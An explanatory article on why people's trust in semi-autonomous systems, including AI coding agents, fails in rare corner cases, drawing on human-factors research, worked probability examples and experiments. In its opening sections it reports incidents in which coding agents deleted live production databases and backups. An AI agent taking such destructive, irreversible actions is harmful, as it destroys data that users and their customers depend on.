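# Trust in semi-autonomous systems and why it fails in corner cases

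## What trust, reliance and corner cases mean

A semi-autonomous system does part of a task by itself while a person supervises it, approves what it does or takes over from it. Examples include cars that steer themselves while the driver watches, many robots, and AI systems that write and run software. People who work with such a system come to trust it because it usually does well. But they see it mostly in ordinary situations, so they may trust it too much in a corner case, which is a rare situation, often an unusual combination of conditions, where the system may behave differently than it usually does. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about trust in automation since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

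Suppose a software developer works with an AI agent, an AI system that can use tools to do things such as run commands or send messages. Before each command, the agent asks for her approval with a permission prompt. For six weeks the requests are routine, such as running the tests, installing a package, or deleting the temporary database that the tests have filled. None of the commands does any harm, and she goes from reading the prompts closely to glancing at them. Then she moves to a new laptop and forgets to copy a settings file, so the database name in the agent's command now points to the live database with all the customers' records. The agent asks to delete the database in the same words it has used dozens of times before, and she approves the request.

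Something similar happened in February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Fortune (2026) traced the root cause to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, after which the agent erased the live system instead of just the duplicates. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Tom's Hardware explained that this description also covered Grigorev's course platform, DataTalks.Club. One "destroy" operation took down both sites, along with a database holding two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. In his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev wrote that he had been "overly reliant" on the agent.

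That phrase could mean that he thought too highly of the agent, or that he checked it too little, whatever he thought of it. Researchers have separate words for these faults, which call for different remedies.

### Who acts, who watches and who can stop it

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate on its own under some conditions but may need a person to step in before it reaches its goal. These systems divide the work between person and machine in very different ways. A car with partial driving automation (Level 2 on the scale of SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineering) steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road the whole time and can take over with the wheel or the brake. The Curiosity rover on Mars drives itself and also does part of the watching. When it detects certain irregularities,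 it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers on Earth to assess the situation and make a new plan. The developer's AI agent acts, while she watches it and stops it through the permission prompt.

Stopping a system takes time, which isn't always available. The rover can sit still while the engineers think, but a car in traffic can't, and Zilberstein warns that a driver who gets control back at short notice is unlikely to understand the situation well enough to decide. AI agents can act even faster. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent, unlike a conversational chatbot, can search files, use login keys and contact outside services on a user's behalf. It reports that the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, said a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. Approval before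 an action is most valuable when the action could lead to what Zilberstein calls a dead end, a state from which a system can no longer reach its goal, even with human help. His example is a rover with a drained battery that it cannot recharge; a deleted database with no surviving copy would be another.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the system act, accepting its output or leaving it unchecked. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Workload, self-confidence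 and lack of time also affect intentions and behaviour, so trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each change without the others. If the developer has a demonstration in an hour, she may rely on the agent more, approving prompts without reading them, even though she trusts it no more than before. If a colleague tells her about Grigorev's database, she may trust the agent less, but it works as well as before, and she keeps approving prompts at the same rate because she is under orders to use it. With the new laptop, the agent becomes much less trustworthy for deleting databases, but her trust and reliance don't change because nothing on the screen looks different.

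Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, point out that the other much-cited definition of trust, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. A driver may say she trusts her car's navigation system but still take her usual road at rush hour. Lee and See would say that she trusts the system but does not rely on it, while Mayer and his co-authors would say that she did not trust it on that occasion. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it affects how to read a study. A questionnaire that asks people how far they trust a system measures the attitude, and as Wisniewski and colleagues note, people's words and actions frequently conflict.

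### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the grounds for trusting a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, now and in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended.

The developer has seen six weeks of the agent's performance. She knows much less about its process, that is, whether it checks where a database name leads before it deletes anything or simply repeats a command that worked last time. She may know nothing about its purpose except that the maker sells it as a coding assistant, which leaves open whether the designers meant it to have access to live customer data. According to Lee and See, people can fill such gaps by inference, and they often infer process from performance.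 The developer does this when she concludes that the agent must be checking because it has always deleted the right database. Her evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the six weeks would have looked the same if the agent never checked.

Lee and See add, drawing on research about relationships between people, that trust tends to be robust when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one. Robust trust can still be inaccurate. A driver who has read the brochure, likes the manufacturer and has had a good year on the motorway may firmly hold a mistaken view of the car.

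### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust "overtrust" when it exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" when it falls short of them. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between situations the system handles well and those it handles badly. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

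Calibration alone is not enough, as some invented figures show. Suppose the agent gets 999 of 1,000 deletions right on the old laptop and 6 of 10 right on a new machine with a missing settings file. If the developer expects it to be right about 99 times in 100 wherever it runs, her trust fits its overall record well, because it does nearly all its work on the old laptop. But her trust has almost no resolution, and she badly overtrusts the agent on the new machine.

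Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust, functional and temporal. With high functional specificity, the developer would trust the agent to write tests but be wary when it deletes things, rather than hold one opinion of the whole agent. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by a new context, while low temporal specificity means that trust reflects only the system's long-run capability. Resolution and temporal specificity matter most in corner cases. Long use may give someone roughly the right opinion of a system on average, but to lower their trust at the right time, they need either a sign that something has changed or some knowledge of how the system works.

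Even well-calibrated trust can lead to a bad decision. Wisniewski and colleagues argue that people weigh how trustworthy a system seems against how they expect things to go without it. A driver may judge her navigation system accurately and still follow it onto a worse road because she underrates her own ability to find the way. Better information about the system would not correct that mistake.

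### Too much trust and too little

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people's use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is automating a function, as designers and managers sometimes do, without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it.

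Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators undermined the potential benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

Disuse also has risks. If the developer reacts to the lost database by forbidding the agent to run any command, she goes back to typing everything herself, and she will make mistakes too, some of which the agent would have avoided. Whether the ban helps her depends on how she and the agent compare at each job, and she can learn little about that from a single dramatic failure.

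False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how seldom the danger occurs. When most alarms are false, people learn to ignore them and may then ignore a true one. Rarity can therefore raise or lower trust. People tend to overtrust a system that seldom fails, but they can come to distrust a warning system for a rare danger because it sounds too often.

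### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, and so missing failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a matter of attention and distinguishes it from trust, because other work may draw a person's attention away from a system even when she trusts it little. A trusting disposition does not reliably produce complacency either. Lee and See cite an experiment on automation of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Merritt and colleagues observe that this questionnaire seems to have asked mainly about trust.

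Some researchers infer complacency, or too little checking, from a missed failure. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because the outcome then forms part of the definition. Other researchers compare how often a person checks with an optimal rate. This seems the better approach, since it allows that someone who looks away from a very reliable machine to attend to urgent work may be acting sensibly. But it requires an estimate of the optimal rate, and that estimate would be close to a guess for a coding agent whose rare failures nobody has counted.

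Automation bias is following a system's output, or doing nothing because the system is silent, despite evidence that the system is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connect it with errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system has not told her to. The developer commits an error of commission if she reads the prompt, notices that the database name looks like the live one, and approves the deletion because she assumes the agent has worked it out. She commits an error of omission if the test log on her screen shows a failure that the agent does not mention, and she releases the software without investigating. If she approves the deletion without reading the prompt, the database is still lost, but the fault is complacency, because she never took in the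 evidence she needed to weigh.

Researchers draw the line between complacency and automation bias differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct performance, and they associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey classify errors of omission under automation bias, and conclude that the two phenomena overlap, with attention central to both. An accident report or a log often shows only that someone approved a bad action. Investigators need further evidence, such as a record of where she was looking, to tell whether she failed to look or looked and deferred to the system.

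### Edge cases and corner cases

Engineers often use "edge case" and "corner case" interchangeably, and those who distinguish them disagree about how. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) reports a proposal under which an edge case has one extreme condition, such as exceptionally poor visibility, while a corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* mentions a different convention, in which a corner case has two or more values at their extremes at once. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases for driving systems, defines a corner case as one outside the normal operating parameters.

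Corner cases that combine ordinary conditions are the most instructive about trust, because nothing in them has to look alarming. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, and only their arrangement distinguishes the two scenes. The developer's case also combines ordinary events, since people change laptops, forget files and delete test databases every day.

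"Rare" is also relative. Rahmani and colleagues adopt a definition that counts a situation as rare if it still occurs often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. The definition also includes new things that soon become common, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on the streets.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, instead define a corner case by the training data. A new observation is a corner case if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where *x* is what the sensor records, *y* is its correct label, and *P* is the probability distribution of the training data. The scene may contain an unfamiliar object, such as an aeroplane on the road, or the whole image may have changed while its contents are familiar, as when a system trained only in clear weather is used in fog. The definition sets no threshold for "near zero",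 but it avoids some oddities of earlier classifications. One of these lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although, as Schmidt and colleagues point out, some automated cars on sale operate only in traffic jams.

Under this definition, a corner case stops being one once engineers add examples of it to the training data. Koopman is less sure that adding examples will fix the vehicle's behavior. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He also counts any mistake by an automated vehicle, except one caused by an equipment defect, as an edge case, because it shows that the vehicle had too little training for that situation. That rule is useful to engineers looking for gaps in training, but it means that calling a mistake an edge case doesn't explain it, and Koopman objects to companies using the term as an excuse.

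Calling a situation rare is therefore incomplete without saying whether it is rare for the driver, the car or both. A driver from a hot country may meet her first snow in a car trained on many winters. The snow is new only to her, and she may trust the car too little. When a town's road floods for the first time, the situation may be new to both driver and car, but the driver can at least see that something is strange. She gets no such hint when the situation is rare only in the training data. High-visibility vests, for example, are an everyday sight to her but will be scarce in data from a fleet that avoided construction zones. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had left out rain and construction zones. A driver using such a system would have no reason to watch the car more closely when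 she saw a worker in a yellow vest.

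## Why a good record says little about rare situations

The developer's six good weeks with her agent are evidence she should use, but even if she reasons sensibly from everything she has seen, she can learn very little about how the agent will behave in a corner case.

### How trust follows experience

A system's own performance appears to influence trust in it more than any other factor researchers have measured. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it, compared with 0.22 for personal characteristics such as a general readiness to trust.

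In 1992 Lee and Moray modelled how trust changed over time in people who were running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust at each moment depended on trust at the moment before, on how well the plant had performed and on whether a fault had occurred. With some details left out, the model has this form:

*T*ₜ = *a* × *T*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *P*ₜ − *c* × *F*ₜ

Here *T* is trust, *P* is performance, and *F* is 1 when there is a fault and 0 otherwise. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier trust that carries over. A fault initially lowers trust by *c*, and this drop shrinks by the factor *a* with each further use. If *a* were 0.8, about 11% of the drop would remain after ten more uses. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia for this reason, and report that an equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in a later study.

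Lee and See also distinguish acute failures, after which the automation works as before, from chronic ones, which come from a lasting defect such as a software bug. Trust drops after an acute failure and then recovers. With a chronic failure, it keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. A weakness in corner cases is chronic, because it remains until someone fixes it, but it looks acute to the user because the system fails once and then works again when ordinary situations return. If the agent had deleted something minor on an unfamiliar machine in the second week, the developer's trust would probably have recovered by the sixth.

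Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of good and bad experiences. They use the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*_f to β. The predicted trust is the mean, α/(α + β).

Guo and Yang fitted this model to data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, with the help of an imperfect automatic detector. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for most people a failure lowered trust more than a success raised it. Some participants' trust changed less smoothly, and Guo and Yang class them as "oscillators" or "disbelievers".

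If a system's reliability *r* stays constant, trust in this model settles at *rw*ₛ/(*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f). With the weights Guo and Yang use to illustrate the model, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at about 78%, which is too low. For a system that succeeds 99.85% of the time, it settles at 99.6%, because failures are so rare that their extra weight hardly matters. The detector in the experiment had a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, so its users saw many failures and had far more chances to correct their opinion than someone whose system fails once in several hundred uses.

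The model has one count for all situations, so a failure on snow and a failure on a dry road have the same effect. Suppose a driver gives successes and failures equal weight and has seen 1,000 successes. A single failure then lowers her expected success rate from about 99.9% to 99.8%. That change is reasonable if failures happen at random, but much too small if the car failed because it can't cope with snow.

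People do make some distinctions when deciding what to trust. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar, independent controllers, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Users can tell separate controllers apart, but the boundary between ordinary cases and corner cases often falls within a single function, such as deleting a database, and nothing on the screen marks it.

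Users can also learn from one another. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and robots, extends the Beta count to second-hand experience. A person adds to her count of good experiences when a teammate trusts the robot more than she does, in proportion to the gap between them and to her trust in the teammate. In this model, teammates share only how much they trust the robot, not the corner cases they have met. Sharing those cases should help, since ten colleagues will meet more of them than one. The developer would learn far more from hearing that a colleague's agent deleted the wrong database after he changed laptops than from hearing that he trusts the agent slightly less than she does.

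A user's own record of an agent may also overstate its reliability. Muir and Moray found that the more people trusted automation, the less they monitored it. A failure that nobody notices counts as a success in that record. Lee and See point out that trust may then keep growing despite occasional faults.

### What a run of successes can prove

In the Beta model, a person who regards every value of a system's failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely starts with α and β both equal to 1. If successes and failures each have a weight of 1, then after *n* successes and no failures, α is *n* + 1 and β is still 1. Her expected failure rate, β/(α + β), is therefore 1/(*n* + 2). That is one in 10 after 8 flawless uses, one in 100 after 98, and one in 1,000 after 998.

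These are averages over the rates that remain possible, and the true rate could be a good deal higher. The rule of three gives a rough upper limit. If the system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 flawless uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A system that fails on average once in 100 uses would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

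The developer would need 30,000 flawless uses to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. At 50 approved commands a day, that would take 600 working days.

Even this is optimistic, because both formulas assume that each use is an independent test and that future uses will resemble past ones. The agent used the same settings file every time it deleted a database on the old laptop, so those dozens of deletions were more like one repeated test than dozens of independent ones. They give her almost no information about how the agent would behave on a machine where the file is missing.

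### A worked example

In this invented example, ordinary cases make up 99.8% of an AI agent's uses, and it succeeds in 99.95% of them. Corner cases make up the other 0.2%, and it succeeds in half of those. In 100,000 uses, it will fail about 50 times in ordinary cases and 100 times in corner cases. Its overall success rate is therefore 99.85%, yet two thirds of its failures come from the 0.2% of uses that are corner cases.

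After 200 uses, a person has a 67% chance of never having met a corner case (0.998 to the power of 200) and a 74% chance of having seen no failure at all. If she started with no idea of the failure rate and has seen no failure, she should expect the agent to fail about 0.5% of the time. That is more than three times the true average of 0.15%, so on the whole she trusts the agent slightly too little. But in a corner case the agent fails 50% of the time, about a hundred times as often as she expects.

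Meeting a corner case may not correct her. The agent will succeed half the time, and if she notices that the situation was unusual, she may conclude that it handles unusual situations well. She would need to see five successes in a row to rule out a 50% failure rate in corner cases at the 95% level, and it would take her about 2,500 uses to meet five corner cases.

The company that makes the agent could learn much faster than any one user. A thousand people with 200 uses each would together meet about 400 corner cases and see 300 failures, 200 of them in corner cases. Few users would see more than one of those 200, but an engineer who received all the reports might well spot what they had in common.

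The example depends on corner cases being rare. If they made up 5% of uses, a typical user would meet ten in her first 200 uses, see about five failures, and soon learn to be careful.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking the agent's work takes time, and most checks find nothing. On average, a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of a failure, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss it would otherwise cause, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a failure costs the user 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, and a check takes 2 minutes and catches 90% of failures. Averaged over all uses in the example, a check saves 0.0015 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 1.35 minutes, so it isn't worth making. In an ordinary case it saves only 0.45 minutes. In a corner case it saves 450.

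The table compares three policies over 1,000 uses, of which two on average are corner cases.

| Policy | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to failures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never check | 0 | 1,499 | 1,499 |
| Check every use | 2,000 | 150 | 2,150 |
| Check only corner cases | 4 | 599 | 603 |

A user who can recognise corner cases saves about 60% of the total by checking only those. If she can't recognise them, she does best by never checking.

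A fairly weak sign of trouble would be enough to make checking worthwhile. Checking breaks even when the probability of failure is *c*/(*dL*), here about 0.22%. If moving to a new laptop doubled the share of corner cases from 0.2% to 0.4%, a check would save about 2.25 minutes on average and would be worth making. The developer only has to know that a new machine makes surprises more likely, and check for a while after she changes machines, even if she doesn't know that her settings file is missing.

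This arithmetic supports the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that reduced monitoring can be rational. As Lee and See present it, people may settle into a pattern of monitoring that he called "eutactic", which is optimal because it balances the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure. Even someone who monitors this way will miss some failures.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable incurred larger penalties, although they became more efficient over time. In that model the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the simple rule above a check is worth less as failures become rarer. Whether monitoring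 counts as efficient therefore depends partly on which penalties the modeller includes.

Moray's argument is much less reassuring when the user cannot tell ordinary cases from corner cases. Never checking is still her best policy on average, but it means she skips the check worth 450 minutes along with all those worth less than one minute. Her behaviour is rational given what she knows, so the remedy is to give her more information about which cases need checking.

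She also has to estimate the probability of failure from her own record. If she started with no knowledge of it, she would need 448 uses without a failure before the failure rate she expected fell to the break-even point. About half of all users would get that far without a failure. They would then have good reason to stop checking, and many of them would not have met a corner case.

The argument also fails when the loss is ruinous. Suppose a deleted database would mean a million minutes of lost work, or roughly nine years for one person. With the same agent and the same record, a check now saves 1,350 minutes on average and still takes only 2. The break-even probability falls to about two in a million, and by the rule of three it would take some 1.35 million flawless uses to show that the agent was that safe. Averages are also a poor guide for a small company that could not survive the loss,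 because it would close before the minutes saved on later uses could make up for it. And the loss often falls on someone else, such as the company's customers or a pedestrian, while the user alone spends time on the check.

The chance of catching a failure also varies. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that people detect a signal less often when it is rarer, and that they look less at the raw information when automation handles a task. If the catch rate in the example fell from 90% to 30%, a check in a corner case would still save 150 minutes. But the average check would save only 0.45 minutes, so a user who judged by the average would have even less reason to check.

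### Why people misjudge which cases are hard

A user who wants to check the right cases needs to know roughly where the system is likely to fail. With a human colleague, she can usually guess. Someone who can solve a hard problem in a subject can nearly always solve an easy one, and a driver who notices a pedestrian in a grey coat at dusk will notice one in a yellow vest at noon. The same guess about pedestrians would have been wrong for the perception system that Koopman's team tested.

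Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, in subjects from mathematics and literature to law and business, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

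For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. When it did, the changes were regular enough for a language-processing program to learn to predict them. This suggests that people's mistakes about AI are partly shared and do not simply cancel out, so many users of the same system may misjudge it in the same situations.

A mathematical argument in the paper shows why this matters. The usual way to evaluate a model *f* is to test it on a fixed set of questions. In practice people choose which questions to give it, and their choice depends on what they have seen it do. Its performance in use is then

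Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of uses that people give to question *x* after getting to know the model, *t* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the sum runs over all questions. A better model can therefore do worse in use, if its successes encourage people to give it questions that it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other, more capable model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user of the arithmetic model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user of the more capable model sees it solve advanced problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, it gets a third wrong.

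Vafa and colleagues used their model of how people generalise to calculate how well various language models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. But when the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction.

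The study is limited because its participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models from a single answer, while the developer has had six weeks with one agent, and because the language models it evaluated are now more than two years old. More experience should improve people's guesses about common tasks but is less likely to help with rare ones. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) argues that people need meaningful feedback on performance to tell an AI system's strengths from its weaknesses, and corner cases very seldom provide that feedback.

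Users who try to check sensibly may be the most at risk. A user who saves her checks for tasks that look difficult will review complicated code but approve a routine deletion without checking it. If the agent is weak at deletions, she is putting her effort into checking the wrong tasks.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", mostly with chemical plants and other industrial processes in mind. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people with the parts that are too hard to automate. The person ends up with an odd collection of jobs, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

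The person supervising a semi-autonomous system is badly placed to monitor it or to judge its decisions. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, however motivated they are. An alarm can help with some of the monitoring, but someone has to notice if it stops working. And if the designers chose a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, it is strange to ask that person to judge whether its decisions are right.

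Taking over from a machine is hard because people need practice to stay skilled, and they get less of it when the machine does the work. Gouraud and colleagues list a loss of manual skill, a weaker sense of control and a feeling of distance from the system among the effects of moving people from direct control to monitoring. Yet taking over is likely to require more skill than usual, because something unusual has probably caused the machine to fail. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

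Suppose engineers make the agent in the worked example ten times better at ordinary cases, so that it fails in only 0.005% of them, and leave its handling of corner cases unchanged. Overall success rises to about 99.9%, and users lose less time. Corner cases now account for 95% of all failures instead of two thirds, and the average saving from a check drops from 1.35 minutes to 0.94. Users will have less reason to check the agent and fewer small failures to practise on, while a corner case is as dangerous as before.

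Bainbridge's argument undermines the assumption that a person remains an equally good backup while the machine improves. It does not show that automation makes things worse overall, because a plant or a car that fails less often may be safer even if people handle the remaining failures badly.

### How an expected outcome can hide a danger

In the cases so far, people were not looking or did not know where to look. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation of how someone can look straight at a danger and still fail to react. It draws on predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds mainly to the prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual input. A person can remove an error by changing the prediction or by acting to change what she senses.

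When a car gets closer to the vehicle in front, that vehicle's image grows in the driver's eyes, an effect known as looming. The usual view is that drivers brake when looming becomes strong enough. Engström and colleagues suggest that they brake in response to looming they did not expect. Both views lead to much the same prediction if the vehicle ahead brakes without warning, because the driver expected no looming, but their predictions differ when she expects some.

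Their example is a near-crash recorded in everyday traffic. A driver comes up behind a truck that is about to leave the road. The truck looks larger as she approaches, but she doesn't slow down, presumably because in her experience exiting trucks are gone by the time she reaches them. This time a vehicle she hasn't noticed blocks the truck, which stops in the middle of the road. For the first few seconds, the scene looks the same as it would if the truck were exiting normally. When it starts to differ from what she expected, she has little time left to brake or steer. In three of thirty heavy-vehicle crashes that the researchers had analysed, drivers on a slip road kept up their speed towards a stopped vehicle, apparently because they expected to merge before they reached it.

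Drivers can learn the same kind of expectation from a driver-assistance system such as adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the car in front. Someone who uses it every day gets used to seeing the car ahead grow larger for a moment before the system brakes. When the system fails to brake, the failure begins the same way as hundreds of successes, so the driver can't recognize it until the braking she expects doesn't happen. Something similar happens to the developer when she sees a permission prompt in familiar words.

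In this theory, every prediction has a precision, which is how certain the brain is of it. Engström and colleagues propose that trust in automation is the precision of a person's predictions about what the system will do. On this view, people look around to reduce uncertainty, so a driver who is already certain that the car will stay in its lane sees nothing to gain from watching it. This would explain why drivers monitor the system less as their trust rises, without assuming that they are lazy.

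It also distinguishes several ways a driver can be surprised. Her prediction may be wrong. When Finland and Sweden introduced more two-way cycle lanes, drivers turning right kept looking mainly to the left, where the traffic had always come from, and some hit cyclists coming from the right. Or she may be right about what usually happens but too sure of it. Engström and colleagues give the example of a driver who has seldom used a steering system on snow, where it is unreliable, but is as confident in it there as anywhere else. Finally, her prediction and her confidence may both be justified, and something very improbable happens anyway. Engström and colleagues call this more or less "bad luck" and connect it with Moray's argument that nobody can guard against everything.

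In the worked example, the agent fails about once in 670 uses overall, but half the time in corner cases like this one. Someone who knew only the average would say the user had bad luck, while someone who knew this was a corner case would say she was far too certain. Whether her trust was reasonable therefore depends on whether she could have known it was a corner case.

People can also be less certain than they need to be, and this may protect them. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, crashes fell sharply, although many people had expected more of them. Crashes took two years to return to their earlier level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers no longer trusted their expectations and so took more care, until experience made them confident again.

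The account is still largely a proposal. The recordings show what drivers did, and the researchers infer what the drivers expected. A driver who was thinking about something else might also have braked late behind the truck, and other theories could explain why Swedish drivers were careful in 1967. A better test is to give people a reliable system, let them get used to it, and then put an obstacle in front of them while recording where they look. Volvo did this in a test-track study, and some drivers hit an obstacle they had been looking at.

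## Experiments with people supervising machines, robots and cars

Experiments like Volvo's go back to the early 1990s. In most of them, people get used to a machine that works, then the experimenters make it fail and count how many people notice in time. Because experimenters can choose what the machine does beforehand and when it fails, experiments are the best evidence on whether a good record makes people miss failures. They are much weaker evidence on how often this happens in ordinary life.

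### Watching gauges on a screen

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the first of two experiments, people did two tasks by hand, keeping a marker on target and managing the fuel. The third task was to watch the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automatic routine caught most of them, and the person had to catch the rest.

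For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the changing routine noticed roughly four in five of the malfunctions it missed, while people with a constant one noticed about a third.

Merritt and colleagues object when researchers infer from a missed failure that someone checked too little. That inference is better supported in this comparison, because everyone had the same kind of failure to find and only the routine's history differed. The weaker constant routine missed 7 malfunctions in 16, more than the changing routine missed on average, so the people using it had good reason to watch closely. Yet people with constant routines, weak and strong together, did far worse at catching failures than people with the changing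 routine. Perhaps a change in performance makes people look again. Or perhaps people who overlook most of a machine's failures don't find out how bad it is.

In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them when they had other things to do. Most people who use automation have other things to do, and often that is why they use it, as when the developer runs an agent so that she can think about something else while it works.

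Failures in these experiments came every few minutes, far too often to be called rare. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied how people handle just one. Participants monitored a simple display, a complex display, or a complex display while doing other tasks. In the first and third groups, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. The group with only the complex display did equally well early and late, perhaps because the display gave them enough to think about.

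The decline with the simple display suggests that people can get worse at monitoring a machine without forming a complicated theory of what it can do, perhaps after only twenty minutes in which nothing goes wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not cure it.

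### When the machine does more of the job

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) pooled 18 experiments to see how automating more of a job affects human performance. They used a scale with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The "degree of automation" rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

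As the degree of automation rose, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. An agent that proposes deleting a database has chosen the action, even if it asks the developer first, whereas a tool that marks the database's name as live is safer because it leaves her to decide what to do.

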